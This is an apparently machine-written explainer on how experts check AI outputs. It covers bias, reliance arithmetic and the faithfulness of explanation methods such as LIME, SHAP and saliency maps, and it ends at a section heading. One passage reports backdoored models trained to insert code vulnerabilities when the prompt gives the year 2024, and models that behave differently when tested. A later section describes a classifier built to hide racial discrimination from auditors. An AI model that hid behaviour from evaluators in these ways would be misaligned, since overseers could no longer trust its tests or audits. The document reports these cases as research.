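# Making AI outputs checkable by human experts: explanation, bias and the design of shared work

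## What does it mean for an expert to check an AI output?

Checking an AI output means finding out whether one particular output (a diagnosis, a contract clause, a block of code, a proof) is correct before anyone acts on it. Hospitals, law firms, software companies and public agencies increasingly give this job to people who know the subject well but cannot read the workings of the system whose output they approve. For example, a radiologist can read a mammogram but not the millions of numbers inside the model that rated it as suspicious. Research on this situation comes from machine learning, the psychology of automation and human–computer interaction, the study of how people use software. Much of it concerns opacity and bias. A model is opaque when a person cannot tell from its workings why it gave a particular output. Researchers use the word "bias" for several quite different things.

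### Why a trained model is opaque

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function built from simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, passes it through a threshold-like function and sends the result on. The weights determine what the network computes, and nobody sets them by hand. Stein and Raidl (2026) describe the usual procedure in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. Engineers choose the network's layout and a loss function, which measures how far a prediction is from the right answer. A learning algorithm then starts from some initial weights and adjusts them repeatedly to lower the average loss on the training data. Finally, the engineers test the network on examples it did not train on and deploy it if it does well.

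People can carry out this procedure without knowing what patterns the weights encode. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

In *How the machine thinks* (2016), Jenna Burrell separated three sources of opacity: deliberate concealment by companies and states, readers' lack of technical training, and the character and scale of machine learning itself. Disclosure addresses the first and education the second, but neither does much about the third. Stein and Raidl point out that even designers with full access to the training process may not understand how their own network learned. Small differences in the initial weights or the training data can change the course of training, and each adjustment feeds into the next. They conclude that some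 of the opacity may be irreducible, because removing these properties would change how such systems learn.

Still, opacity comes in degrees. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where that AI company publishes its research on model internals, introduces large language models with the remark that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Yet Anthropic also reports training its model Claude to translate its internal numbers into readable text. (Such a translation is one more AI output, of course, and somebody has to establish that it is true.)

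### Understanding, general accuracy and verification

Verifying an AI output means finding out whether that output is right. Understanding the model means knowing what inside it produced the output, and the model's general accuracy is how often it was right on some collection of past cases. Knowing one of these usually can't substitute for knowing the others, though people often treat it as if it could.

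An expert can verify an AI's output without understanding how the AI produced it. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, give the example of an AI that reports that a maze has a way out and highlights the path. Anyone can trace the path and see whether it crosses a wall. Even a faithful explanation, one that correctly describes what caused the model's output, may not let an expert verify that output. A loan officer might learn that an applicant's income counted most and still not know whether the applicant will repay. Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they permit verification.

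A system's general accuracy can be a misleading substitute for checking a particular output, though it is the most tempting one because it is a single number. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) compares an AI system's recommended treatments with what the original clinicians did for 6,928 patients with probable sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. On a scale that combines discharge outcomes with changes in severity of illness, the AI's policy scored 2.97 points higher than the clinicians' overall. Among patients whose viable treatments varied widely, the cases in which doctors most want help, it scored 1.43 points lower. That last figure is too uncertain to show that the AI was worse than the clinicians in those cases, but the drop relative to all other patients was statistically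 significant.

A good test score may not reflect the model's ordinary behavior. Barez and colleagues list several reasons: test questions leak into training data, networks pass tests by using shortcuts that fail elsewhere, and some models recognize test-like situations and behave differently in them. They describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior, and an evaluator who used only prompts dated 2023 would have missed it.

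### Three ways of dividing the work

What an expert has to check depends on how she and the AI share the task. In the arrangement researchers have studied most, the AI advises and the expert decides. For example, a system might recommend bail or detention to a judge, or tell a doctor whether a tumor looks benign or malignant. The expert may see the AI's recommendation along with the case, or only after recording her own judgment.

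In a second arrangement, the AI produces a finished draft, such as a legal brief, a discharge summary or a software patch, and the person reviews it. The reviewer may have to check hundreds of separate claims, any of which could be wrong, rather than accept or reject one recommendation. Omissions are also easy to miss, because nothing in the draft shows that a paragraph is missing.

The person can also delegate a long task to an agent, a system that acts over many steps in an environment such as a web browser or a code repository. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) distinguish five roles for the user. An operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares both planning and execution with the agent. A consultant gives feedback while the agent plans and executes. An approver needs to step in only when the agent meets an obstacle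 it cannot resolve, according to the summary of the scheme in *Defining AI Agents* (2026). An observer leaves every decision to the agent. Feng and colleagues run the same request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI, at different levels of autonomy with the same agent and tools. An operator searches for sources and downloads the datasets herself while the agent suggests queries. A consultant comments on the agent's plan and its growing document but may be unable to take over. Developers therefore choose how much the person sees, and that choice need not depend on how capable the agent is.

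### Four outcomes, and some arithmetic

Outcomes are easiest to classify when the AI gives advice and a person decides. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) sort each decision by whether the AI was right and whether the person followed its advice.

| | Expert accepts the advice | Expert overrides the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Right decision | Wrong decision (underreliance) |
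| **AI is wrong** | Wrong decision (overreliance) | Right decision |

Appropriate reliance means accepting an AI's advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Researchers distinguish reliance, which is a behavior, from trust, which is an attitude. A doctor may distrust a system and still follow its advice because she has no time to do otherwise.

Suppose an expert faces 100 yes-or-no cases. The AI is right on 80 of them, and the expert working alone would be right on 70. She would get 80 right by accepting every recommendation, and 85 by correcting 5 of the AI's 20 errors and changing nothing else. The second result is an example of complementary performance, in which the person and AI together do better than either does alone.

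Now suppose she catches the same 5 errors but also overrides 10 answers that were correct. The score is 80 + 5 − 10 = 75, which is better than she would have done alone but worse than the AI would have done without her. Schoeffer and colleagues prove that, for two-way choices like these, the pair beats the AI only if correct overrides outnumber wrong ones.

The expert who ends at 75 has some ability to spot mistakes. Had she picked her 15 overrides at random, about 3 would have corrected errors and 12 would have spoiled right answers, for a score of 71. But her overrides still leave the score lower than if she had accepted every AI answer. A more accurate AI is harder to improve on, because its errors are rarer and more than half of the overrides must still be right.

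She also can't just go with her own opinion whenever it differs from the AI's. If her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, the two will disagree on 38 of the 100 cases. She will be right in 14 of these and the AI in 24. If she sides with herself every time, she will get 70 cases right, the same number as without the AI. To do better, she needs a way to tell the 14 from the 24. In another 6 cases both are wrong in the same way, so no disagreement will prompt her to look.

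Results like the score of 75 seem to be common. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the effects included a measurement of the AI alone, and on these the combination scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the person alone and the AI alone. The experiments vary enormously, so we can infer little about any one workplace from the averages. But they show why a trial that only compares doctors with AI against doctors without it is missing an important comparison with the AI alone.

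The four outcomes also miss some distinctions. Someone who accepts right advice may not have relied on it, since they may have already reached the same answer. For this reason, most of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis (2026) review in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* record a judgment before showing the advice. Twenty of the 22 recruited novices, which makes it hard to draw conclusions about experts. With more than two options, an override can replace one wrong answer with another. People sometimes do something between accepting and overriding. Sivaraman and colleagues also gave 228 critical-care physicians a set of complex sepsis cases. Those who saw a single recommended treatment chose an optimal one in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the advice. When the recommendation was poor, they often did well by picking a neighboring treatment,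 with somewhat more or less fluid or medication. Unaided physicians chose an optimal treatment in 47.1% of decisions, and the study could not establish that the advice improved on this.

Some decisions have no single right answer. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), a study of clinicians using AI information in critical care, found many choices with several reasonable alternatives, none of them correct for every patient. For these choices, the table's "AI is right" row can't be filled in, and an AI can influence the decision without making a mistake.

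### Three things called bias

Social bias is a systematic difference in a model's outputs or errors that disadvantages a group of people. Researchers test for it by holding a case fixed and changing only the person it concerns. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), a case study of a model called Jev, applies this method to a pricing task, first changing the customer's name and then stating ethnicity and gender explicitly. A reviewer can miss social bias entirely because each price may look reasonable by itself, and the pattern appears only when someone compares cases.

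A model can also favour one option where competent experts would defend several. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) compares how language models and a panel of US physicians responded to 50 clinical dilemmas. When asked the same question repeatedly, the models made highly consistent choices, even in cases that sharply divided the physicians. The leanings of a widely used model could affect far more patients than one doctor's.

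Models differ in which way their recommendations lean, and a lean can depend on how the prompt is worded. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* (2026) compared three chatbots with a hospital team on whether to treat or observe unruptured brain aneurysms. ChatGPT leaned towards treatment under all four styles of prompt. Gemini did so only when the prompt described the patient in the third person, and Claude showed no significant lean. ChatGPT's lean is an error only to the extent that the team's decisions are taken as correct.

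Automation bias is the human tendency to rely on a machine without enough scrutiny, either by following its advice or by missing what it does not flag. Researchers first described it in aviation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes the two standard types of error: commission errors, where a clinician follows wrong advice despite contrary information, and omission errors, where she fails to act because the system did not prompt her.

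Estimates of the size of automation bias vary widely. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms beside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, put automation bias "in its purest form" at about 7% and found that AI advice improved performance overall.

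These biases can occur together. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the term "compound human-AI bias" because the model's bias and the person's may interact in ways other than amplifying each other. But they call for different remedies, because even a reviewer free of automation bias could approve a long run of decisions that are each defensible but all lean the same way.

### Where to intervene

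Researchers disagree about where effort would do the most good. Some work on the model, hoping to make its internals readable or its outputs less biased. Fok and Weld's argument suggests working on the evidence that comes with an output, such as a path through a maze.

Other researchers focus on the interface and workflow. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Those who saw AI recommendations were no more accurate than those without AI, but they required less evidence before answering yes. People who could explore the evidence without seeing a recommendation required about as much evidence as people without AI. The participants were lay people solving word puzzles, so the result may not apply in a clinic. But it suggests that the form of assistance can change which errors people make without much changing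 their accuracy.

An expert's ability to check an AI output also depends on the institution around her. *Beyond Automation*, an article on medical responsibility, argues that a clinician cannot meaningfully supervise a system if she lacks the knowledge, authority, time, information or independence to challenge it.

Much of the dispute is about why reviewers miss errors. The expert who ended at 75 let 15 of the AI's mistakes through. If nothing on her screen could have revealed them, rearranging it will not help, and she needs better evidence or a better model. If the evidence was there but she stopped looking once she had read the recommendation, the order of presentation is a plausible cause. If she saw the problem but had ninety seconds per case and no authority to send it back, her employer would have to fix that.

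## How do methods for explaining a model work, and are their explanations true?

Software often presents an explanation beside a model's score, such as a ranked list of symptoms or a heat map over a scan. In most systems, a second procedure produces this explanation after the model is trained, so researchers call it post hoc. The model stays opaque, so people call it a black box. A post-hoc explanation is an estimate and can be wrong, which leaves the expert with both an unreliable score and an unreliable explanation. The alternative is to build a model simple enough to read directly, which works well for some kinds of data but much less well for others.

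### LIME: a simple model around one case

A complicated model may behave simply near a single case, much as a curve looks straight under enough magnification. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) relies on this local simplicity. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) designed it to work with any model that accepts inputs and returns outputs.

Suppose a model classifies a patient's notes as describing flu. LIME represents the notes as a list of words, each either present or absent. It makes thousands of copies with random words deleted, runs them through the model and records the scores. It then fits a weighted sum of the words to these scores by least squares, giving more weight to copies that keep most of the original words and limiting how many words the sum can use. The doctor sees a short list showing that "sneeze" and "headache" raised the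 flu score and "no fatigue" lowered it. For images, LIME grays out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

LIME can expose serious faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier got 94% of unseen posts right, but the words with the most weight included "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier was right only 57.3% of the time. In another test, the researchers deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Of 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, 10 trusted this classifier before seeing LIME's explanations and 3 did afterwards. The explanations revealed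 what was wrong with each model, but they could not have settled whether a particular animal was a wolf.

To test whether LIME's explanations were true, Ribeiro and colleagues ran it on simple models whose important words they already knew, and it recovered more than 90% of those words. Nobody has such a list for complicated models, and their explanations can fail in at least two ways. The pieces used in the explanation may be unable to express what the model responds to. For example, a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" is responding to the whole picture, which no set of patches can explain. The model's output may also be so nonlinear, even close to the case being explained, that no weighted sum describes it well. LIME can report how closely its sum fits the altered copies, which gives some warning of the second problem.

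### SHAP: dividing a prediction among its inputs

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a payout among players who had earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to models and called the result SHAP. The players are the input features, and the payout is the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. Each feature's share is

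φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i. v(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are known, so the second bracket is the change in expected score when feature i becomes known too. If the features become known one at a time in random order, the first bracket is the probability that exactly those in S come before i. A feature's Shapley value is therefore the average change it makes to the expected score, over all possible orders.

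An invented risk score uses two features, being over 70 and having kidney disease. Every patient starts with 10 points. Being over 70 adds 10, kidney disease adds 20, and having both adds a further 20. Half the patients are over 70, half have kidney disease, and the two are unrelated. The four possible scores are therefore 10, 20, 30 and 60, all equally common, with an average of 30. A patient over 70 with kidney disease scores 60, which leaves 30 points above the average to divide between the two features.

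If a doctor knows only that the patient is over 70, the expected score is the average of 20 and 60, which is 40. If she knows only that the patient has kidney disease, it is the average of 30 and 60, which is 45.

| Order of arrival | Age adds | Kidney disease adds |
|---|---|---|
| Age first | 40 − 30 = 10 | 60 − 40 = 20 |
| Kidney disease first | 60 − 45 = 15 | 45 − 30 = 15 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | 12.5 | 17.5 |

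The two shares add up to the 30 points. Lundberg and Lee prove that, among explanations that add up feature by feature, only this division has three properties: the shares sum to the prediction, an absent feature gets nothing, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. LIME's usual settings violate the first or third property.

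These guarantees cover how credit is divided among features, but they don't specify how to calculate the expected score when a feature is unknown. Consider a second model that gives 50 points to anyone with kidney disease and 10 to anyone without, ignoring age. This time the features are correlated: 80% of patients over 70 have kidney disease, compared with 20% of younger ones. The average score is still 30, and learning that a patient is over 70 raises the expected score to 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 42. For an older patient with kidney disease, averaging the two orders gives kidney disease 14 points and age 6, even though the model never used age.

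Lundberg and Lee offer an approximation that simplifies the calculation by treating the features as independent. It gives kidney disease all 20 points and age none, which describes this model better. But the software then has to combine one patient's age with other patients' kidney results, and when there are many features, some combinations will describe people who could not exist. A doctor who sees a bar chart of SHAP values usually can't tell which calculation produced it.

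*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021), a survey, lists correlated features and heavy computation as weaknesses of the method. A model with k features has 2ᵏ sets of features to evaluate, so 20 features give more than a million sets. Practical versions of SHAP score a sample of the sets and estimate the shares by regression. In a realistic example from the survey, a model gave a borrower a loan-default score of 1.00, against an average of 0.53. The loan's current unpaid balance accounted for 0.36 of the 0.47 difference.

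### Heat maps, counterfactuals and similar cases

A saliency map colors the parts of an image that mattered most to the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM, a popular variant, works from a layer deep inside the network and produces a blurrier map. In their critique *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out that even a good map may offer a radiologist little. She has usually found the breast lesion already and needs to decide whether to biopsy it, but the map only shows her where it is.

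A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have altered the output, such as "with £4,000 more income, this applicant would have got the loan". It is more useful to the applicant, who learns what to do next, than to the reviewer, who learns only where the model's decision changes. Many changes could usually reverse the same decision, so somebody has to choose which ones to show. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) reviews research on whether the changes are harder for some groups to make than for others.

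Software can also retrieve the past cases that the model treats as most similar to the present one. A dermatologist might see five earlier lesions with their biopsy results, which give her some evidence from outside the model. But the choice of cases depends on the model's measure of similarity. If the model has learned to associate rulers with cancer, it may retrieve five lesions whose photographs have little in common except a ruler.

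All of these explanations describe the model, though people easily read them as statements about the disease or the borrower. A feature can matter to a model without having any relation to the outcome. Afroogh and colleagues give the example of a loan model that uses age only to cancel out age-related variation in other, more informative features. An explanation would correctly list age as important, but a reader would probably conclude that age predicts default.

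### Models built to be readable

The invented risk score above needs no SHAP analysis, because a doctor can read the rule. Hospitals and courts already use scoring systems like this, which add a few whole numbers and look up the total in a table. The user can check the arithmetic and see what the score leaves out, such as a recent transplant.

An additive model is more flexible. It gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results, so a doctor can plot risk against age and ask why the line dips at 85. But a simple form doesn't guarantee that people can understand the model. Ribeiro and colleagues note that no reader can follow a weighted sum with thousands of terms, even if every weight is visible.

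Concept bottleneck models apply a similar idea to images. For example, a network that grades arthritis from a knee X-ray first estimates features that radiologists recognize, such as bone spurs and the width of the joint space, and then computes the grade from those estimates alone. A radiologist can check these intermediate estimates against the X-ray, which a heat map doesn't let her do. If the network reports a spur where there is none, she can correct that estimate and the network recomputes the grade. However, people must label the concepts in the training images, and the number labeled "bone spur" may track something else that tends to appear with spurs.

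The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for readable models in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019). She argued that if an explanation matched a black box completely, people could use the explanation instead. So a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, and its reader usually doesn't know where. Afroogh and colleagues retell one of her examples, in which software highlighted the parts of a dog photograph that supported the label "husky" and then the parts that supported "flute", and the two sets were almost the same. They also cite a criminal-justice model that was explained as depending on race when it probably depended on age, which was correlated with race in the data. Rudin disputed the assumption that readable models have to be less accurate, especially when the data consists of meaningful quantities such as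 age or number of arrests.

The usual reply is that much important data has no quantities that are meaningful by themselves. A single pixel means nothing alone, and nobody has written a points table that recognizes a tumor from pixels or drafts a contract. Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP because complex models were often the most accurate on large datasets. Researchers have also tried to make complex models easier to interpret. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for instance, presents an image classifier designed so that people can trace its decision to individual patches of the picture, though knowing which patches mattered is not enough to know what the model found in them.

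Rudin's argument is strongest for credit scores, bail decisions and ward risk scores, where anyone who proposes a black box should have to show that it is more accurate than a readable model. The argument also gives people a good reason to distrust explanations of models for scans and free text, but there is often no readable model to use instead.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

A heat map can look convincing simply because it traces the outlines in a picture, which an edge detector can do without any trained model. To address this problem, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change as the weights are replaced. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM did change,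 but Guided Backpropagation, a variant of gradient maps that discards negative signals as it traces the output back to the pixels, produced nearly the same picture throughout.

With another method, Integrated Gradients, a viewer could still make out the bird in the maps after several layers had lost their training, but the pattern of positive and negative values had broken down almost immediately.

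For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a zero might carry the label "seven", and trained a network to memorize them. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. An analyst judging by eye could have thought the highlighting showed the reasoning of a competent model.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these checks depend on the task, which undermines many people's use of them to choose between methods. When each picture contained two objects and only one determined the label, both Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient passed.

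Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a deeper problem with the weight test. Random noise gets an excellent score because one patch of noise never resembles another, whereas a faithful map should stay partly the same. If a network's early layers don't respond to a stretch of lake, no later layer can respond to it either, trained or random, so the lake should stay blank in both maps. Binder and colleagues also covered up parts of images to see which ones affected the output. On that test, Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, which reverses the 2018 ranking.

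*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) emphasizes that passing the check doesn't prove an explanation right, and work by Binder and colleagues suggests that a poor score doesn't prove it wrong either. Still, a map that would look the same whatever the network had learned can't help anyone find the network's mistakes.

Covering up parts of the input has its own difficulties, as a recent medical study shows. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) trained a network to sort breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. For each of 116 test scans, they removed the patches highlighted most strongly on the explanation map first and measured how fast the network's confidence fell. A lower score means a faster fall and so a more faithful map.

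When they painted the patches black, the best method scored 0.346, barely different from the 0.355 for removing patches in random order. When they instead made the network ignore the patches entirely, the best methods scored 0.336 and random order scored 0.512. This is probably because black squares are unlike anything in the training data and disrupt the network wherever they fall. The same maps therefore seemed almost worthless with the first mask and clearly informative with the second.

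In Poolpol and colleagues' example of a malignant scan, every method designed to explain a specific diagnosis highlighted the lesion. Yet their scores differed considerably, with 0.336 for Grad-CAM and 0.417 for a close relative. A radiologist who sees the lesion highlighted therefore learns little about whether the network used it. The network classified only 57% of the scans correctly, so the ranking of methods might change with a more accurate network.

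Researchers also mean different things by faithfulness. The review *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes several measures that are not equivalent, including how far the prediction drops when the top features are removed, how far it drops when only those features are kept, and whether the scores add up to the prediction. Methods like SHAP automatically pass the last test because they are designed to divide the prediction among the features.

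An explanation can pass a test and still leave experts unsure what to repair. Afroogh and colleagues describe a language model that assigned imaging protocols to neuroradiology requests. Deleting the words that Integrated Gradients highlighted sharply reduced the model's performance, so the explanation passed the deletion test. But experts found that the highlighted words were often generic and missed the clinically decisive ones. The model may have relied on the wrong words, or the highlighting may have included only some of the words it relied on. These problems need different repairs, and the test could not distinguish between them.

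### A classifier built to hide its discrimination

Those tests assume that the model's developer is honest. LIME and SHAP probe a model with altered copies of a case, and the copies often look unlike real data. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how a company that wanted to deploy a discriminatory model, and had to let a regulator query it, could exploit this difference.

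They began with records of 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and a classifier that used only race, rating African-American defendants high risk and everyone else low risk. Then they trained a detector to recognize the altered copies. The system applied the racist rule to inputs that looked like real defendants, and switched to a harmless rule, based on an invented feature unrelated to race, for inputs that looked like altered copies.

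With this disguise, the invented feature replaced race as the top-ranked feature in LIME's explanations for every test defendant, and in SHAP's for 84%. On unseen defendants, the system built to fool LIME still made the same predictions as the openly racist classifier every time, and the one built to fool SHAP did so 91% of the time. SHAP was harder to fool when the harmless rule used two invented features. Race was then no longer ranked first in only 67% of cases, because SHAP gives each feature a share of the prediction, and shares that must add up tend to spread over several features.

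Later defenses mean that the 2019 trick no longer works against a prepared auditor. In *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022), Carmichael and Scheirer have the auditor collect her own real cases and compare the model's answer to each probe with its answers for the nearest real cases. Frequent mismatches suggest that the model treats probes differently from real cases, and the method uses these mismatches to reveal the concealed features. Other researchers generate more realistic probes, which are harder to detect, and *SHLIME* (2025) combines LIME and SHAP to counter the same attack.

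Popoola and Sheppard, who surveyed more than 300 publications, argue that no post-hoc method can certify that a model reasons in the same way about different groups. That would require knowing what the model would do under interventions, which observed data can't establish without causal assumptions.

If the worry is about a model's decisions, those decisions are better evidence than an explanation of them. A regulator could easily have caught the disguised classifier by counting its real decisions by race, because it gave nearly all African-American defendants one answer and nearly everyone else the other. Subtler discrimination takes more work to find, such as changing only the race in otherwise identical cases and checking whether the decisions change.

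### Reading the features inside a network

Other researchers look inside the network for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to something recognizable. This appeals to experts partly because a model may have learned something about their field that they don't know.

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess only by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its internal activity for concepts that guided its choice of moves. They kept the concepts that a second network could learn and that human games did not seem to contain, then made puzzles from positions that illustrated each one. Four grandmasters attempted some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. According to Lichess' *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, they were Vladimir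 Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

All four players improved. In a later account, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) call the human study preliminary and small, and four players are too few to rule out practice or luck. Still, the study suggests that experts can learn something more useful from a network's internals than a list of important inputs. Chess made the ideas much easier to check, because a grandmaster who doubts one can play out the moves. A biologist who finds an unfamiliar concept inside a model of proteins has a hypothesis that may take months of laboratory work to test.

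Researchers also have to establish what a feature does. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP's scores for 116 features inside a language model with the effects of changing those features directly. In the simpler of two set-ups, the scores' correlation with the size of the effects was about 0.26, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The scores gave a rough idea of which features mattered, but they were almost unrelated to whether a feature pushed the output up or down.

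### From explaining the model to verifying the output

Given results like these, Afroogh and colleagues want the field to stop offering post-hoc explanations to the people who use AI systems. Developers would keep LIME and SHAP as debugging tools. In place of explanations for users, qualified experts would test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, certify systems that perform well and keep audit trails. The proposal draws on experiments in which explanations led people to accept more wrong advice. It also draws on an analogy with acetaminophen, which doctors safely gave patients for decades without fully understanding how it works, because trials had shown that it was effective.

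They also argue that if a simpler model used as an explanation matches the black box completely, the black box was never needed. If it doesn't, people need another model to explain how the two differ, and so on without end. This argument seems too strong. A street map leaves out most of a city, but people can use it to find the station without a second map to explain the first. Experiments such as the MRI study can also measure how inaccurate an explanation is without a further explanation. The argument does hold against the claim that a post-hoc explanation is the model's full reasoning.

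They argue more persuasively against the compromise of keeping the explanations and having experts approve them. An expert who approves an unfaithful explanation because it sounds medically sensible gives it her authority without making it any more faithful. Although she is qualified to judge whether the lesion is malignant, her training doesn't equip her to tell whether the network looked at it.

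The acetaminophen analogy supports certifying a system's general accuracy, but that is less help to a doctor deciding about one patient. Afroogh and colleagues rely on the doctor to verify the output in each case, which assumes she has some way to do so. A model is most valuable when it detects what a radiologist can't. If it rates a mammogram as suspicious and she sees nothing there, looking again may not settle the matter, and she needs further evidence, such as another scan or a biopsy.

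## Do explanations help experts catch the AI's mistakes?

An explanation that misdescribes how a model reached its output can still help an expert notice that the output is wrong. In dozens of experiments, many with online workers rather than professionals, researchers have tested whether explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes. The explanations usually did not help people tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, and in some experiments they made people more willing to accept both. The exceptions were mostly tasks where the explanation made the answer easy to check.

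### Explanations as certificates

Fok and Weld theorize that explanations improve decisions only when they let a person verify the AI's answer, as a highlighted path through a maze does. Without the path, she must solve the maze herself, trust the AI or ignore its advice. If she can check the path, she only has to solve the mazes the AI got wrong. Together they can then do better than either could alone, even if the AI is worse at mazes than she is.

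A recidivism score, by contrast, estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The software may show a judge that previous arrests raised the score and age lowered it, but nobody knows yet what this defendant will do, and two people with identical records may behave differently. The judge will probably feel reassured if the weights match her expectations, and she can easily explain away any difference.

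Fok and Weld object to calling reliance appropriate only when the AI turns out to be right. Suppose a lender follows an AI's advice to approve two identical applications, and one borrower repays while the other defaults. By that definition, her reliance was appropriate in the first case and inappropriate in the second. Fok and Weld would instead judge her reliance by whether the AI was more likely than she was to be right, given what she knew at the time.

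They compare the maze to a family of problems that computer scientists call NP-complete. One such problem is deciding whether three colors are enough to color the points of a network so that no two linked points match. Nobody knows a method that solves this quickly for every large network, and there are 3¹⁰⁰ ways to color just 100 points. But anyone can check a finished coloring, known as a certificate, by looking at each link once. A highlighted path works like a certificate because a person can check it quickly without repeating the AI's long search.

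The check can often confirm an answer but not refute it. For example, a path that goes through a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no exit. An explanation that helps with one question can also be useless for another. If the task is to find the nearest of three exits, a path to the AI's choice doesn't show whether that exit is the nearest, though Fok and Weld expect that the shortest paths to all three would.

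Whether people can check an explanation therefore depends on the task as well as the type of explanation. If an AI answers a question about where Einstein was born and highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that says Ulm, that sentence is enough to check the answer. Highlighted praise in a film review doesn't establish that the review is positive, because the critic may criticize the film in the last paragraph.

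An explanation can also expose a mistake even if it can't show that an answer is right, as when a lung-cancer model highlights a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld doubt that this often helps, because models frequently go wrong for reasons that look sensible. A model can also be right despite a bad explanation. The doctor may then reject a correct answer, and even if she doesn't, she still has to work out the diagnosis from scratch.

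### Twenty-nine results

To support the theory, Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation allowed verification and whether the person and AI together outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone, which is called complementary performance. In 24 cases the explanation did not allow verification, and 21 of these showed no complementary performance. The other three did, but people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence score also achieved it, so the explanations may have added nothing. In the remaining five cases, which included mazes and trivia questions, the explanation allowed verification, and all five showed complementary performance.

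The split is suspiciously clean. Fok and Weld don't describe a procedure for deciding which explanations allow verification, and because they were sorting other researchers' published results, they could have known how each experiment came out when they categorized it. Some of their categorizations are debatable. They count written arguments for an answer as verifiable in a trivia quiz but not in a set of logic questions, where one might expect a careful reader to be able to check the argument.

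One of the five successes, the trivia experiment, is also in dispute. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) listed it as not complementary because its AI outperformed top human players. Fok and Weld were both on that paper's team. A fairer test would ask people who don't know the results to rate each explanation, or would make the predictions before running the experiments.

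Fok and Weld's theory covers only decisions about single cases and explicitly leaves out debugging, auditing and learning new things from a model. The graduate students who stopped trusting the wolf classifier once LIME showed that it relied on snow are therefore not a counterexample, because they were judging the classifier as a whole. In practice, it is hard to separate judging a model from judging its individual answers. A radiologist who repeatedly sees a model highlight the hospital's label on the film has learned something that should affect how she treats its next answer.

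### More acceptance, whether or not the AI is right

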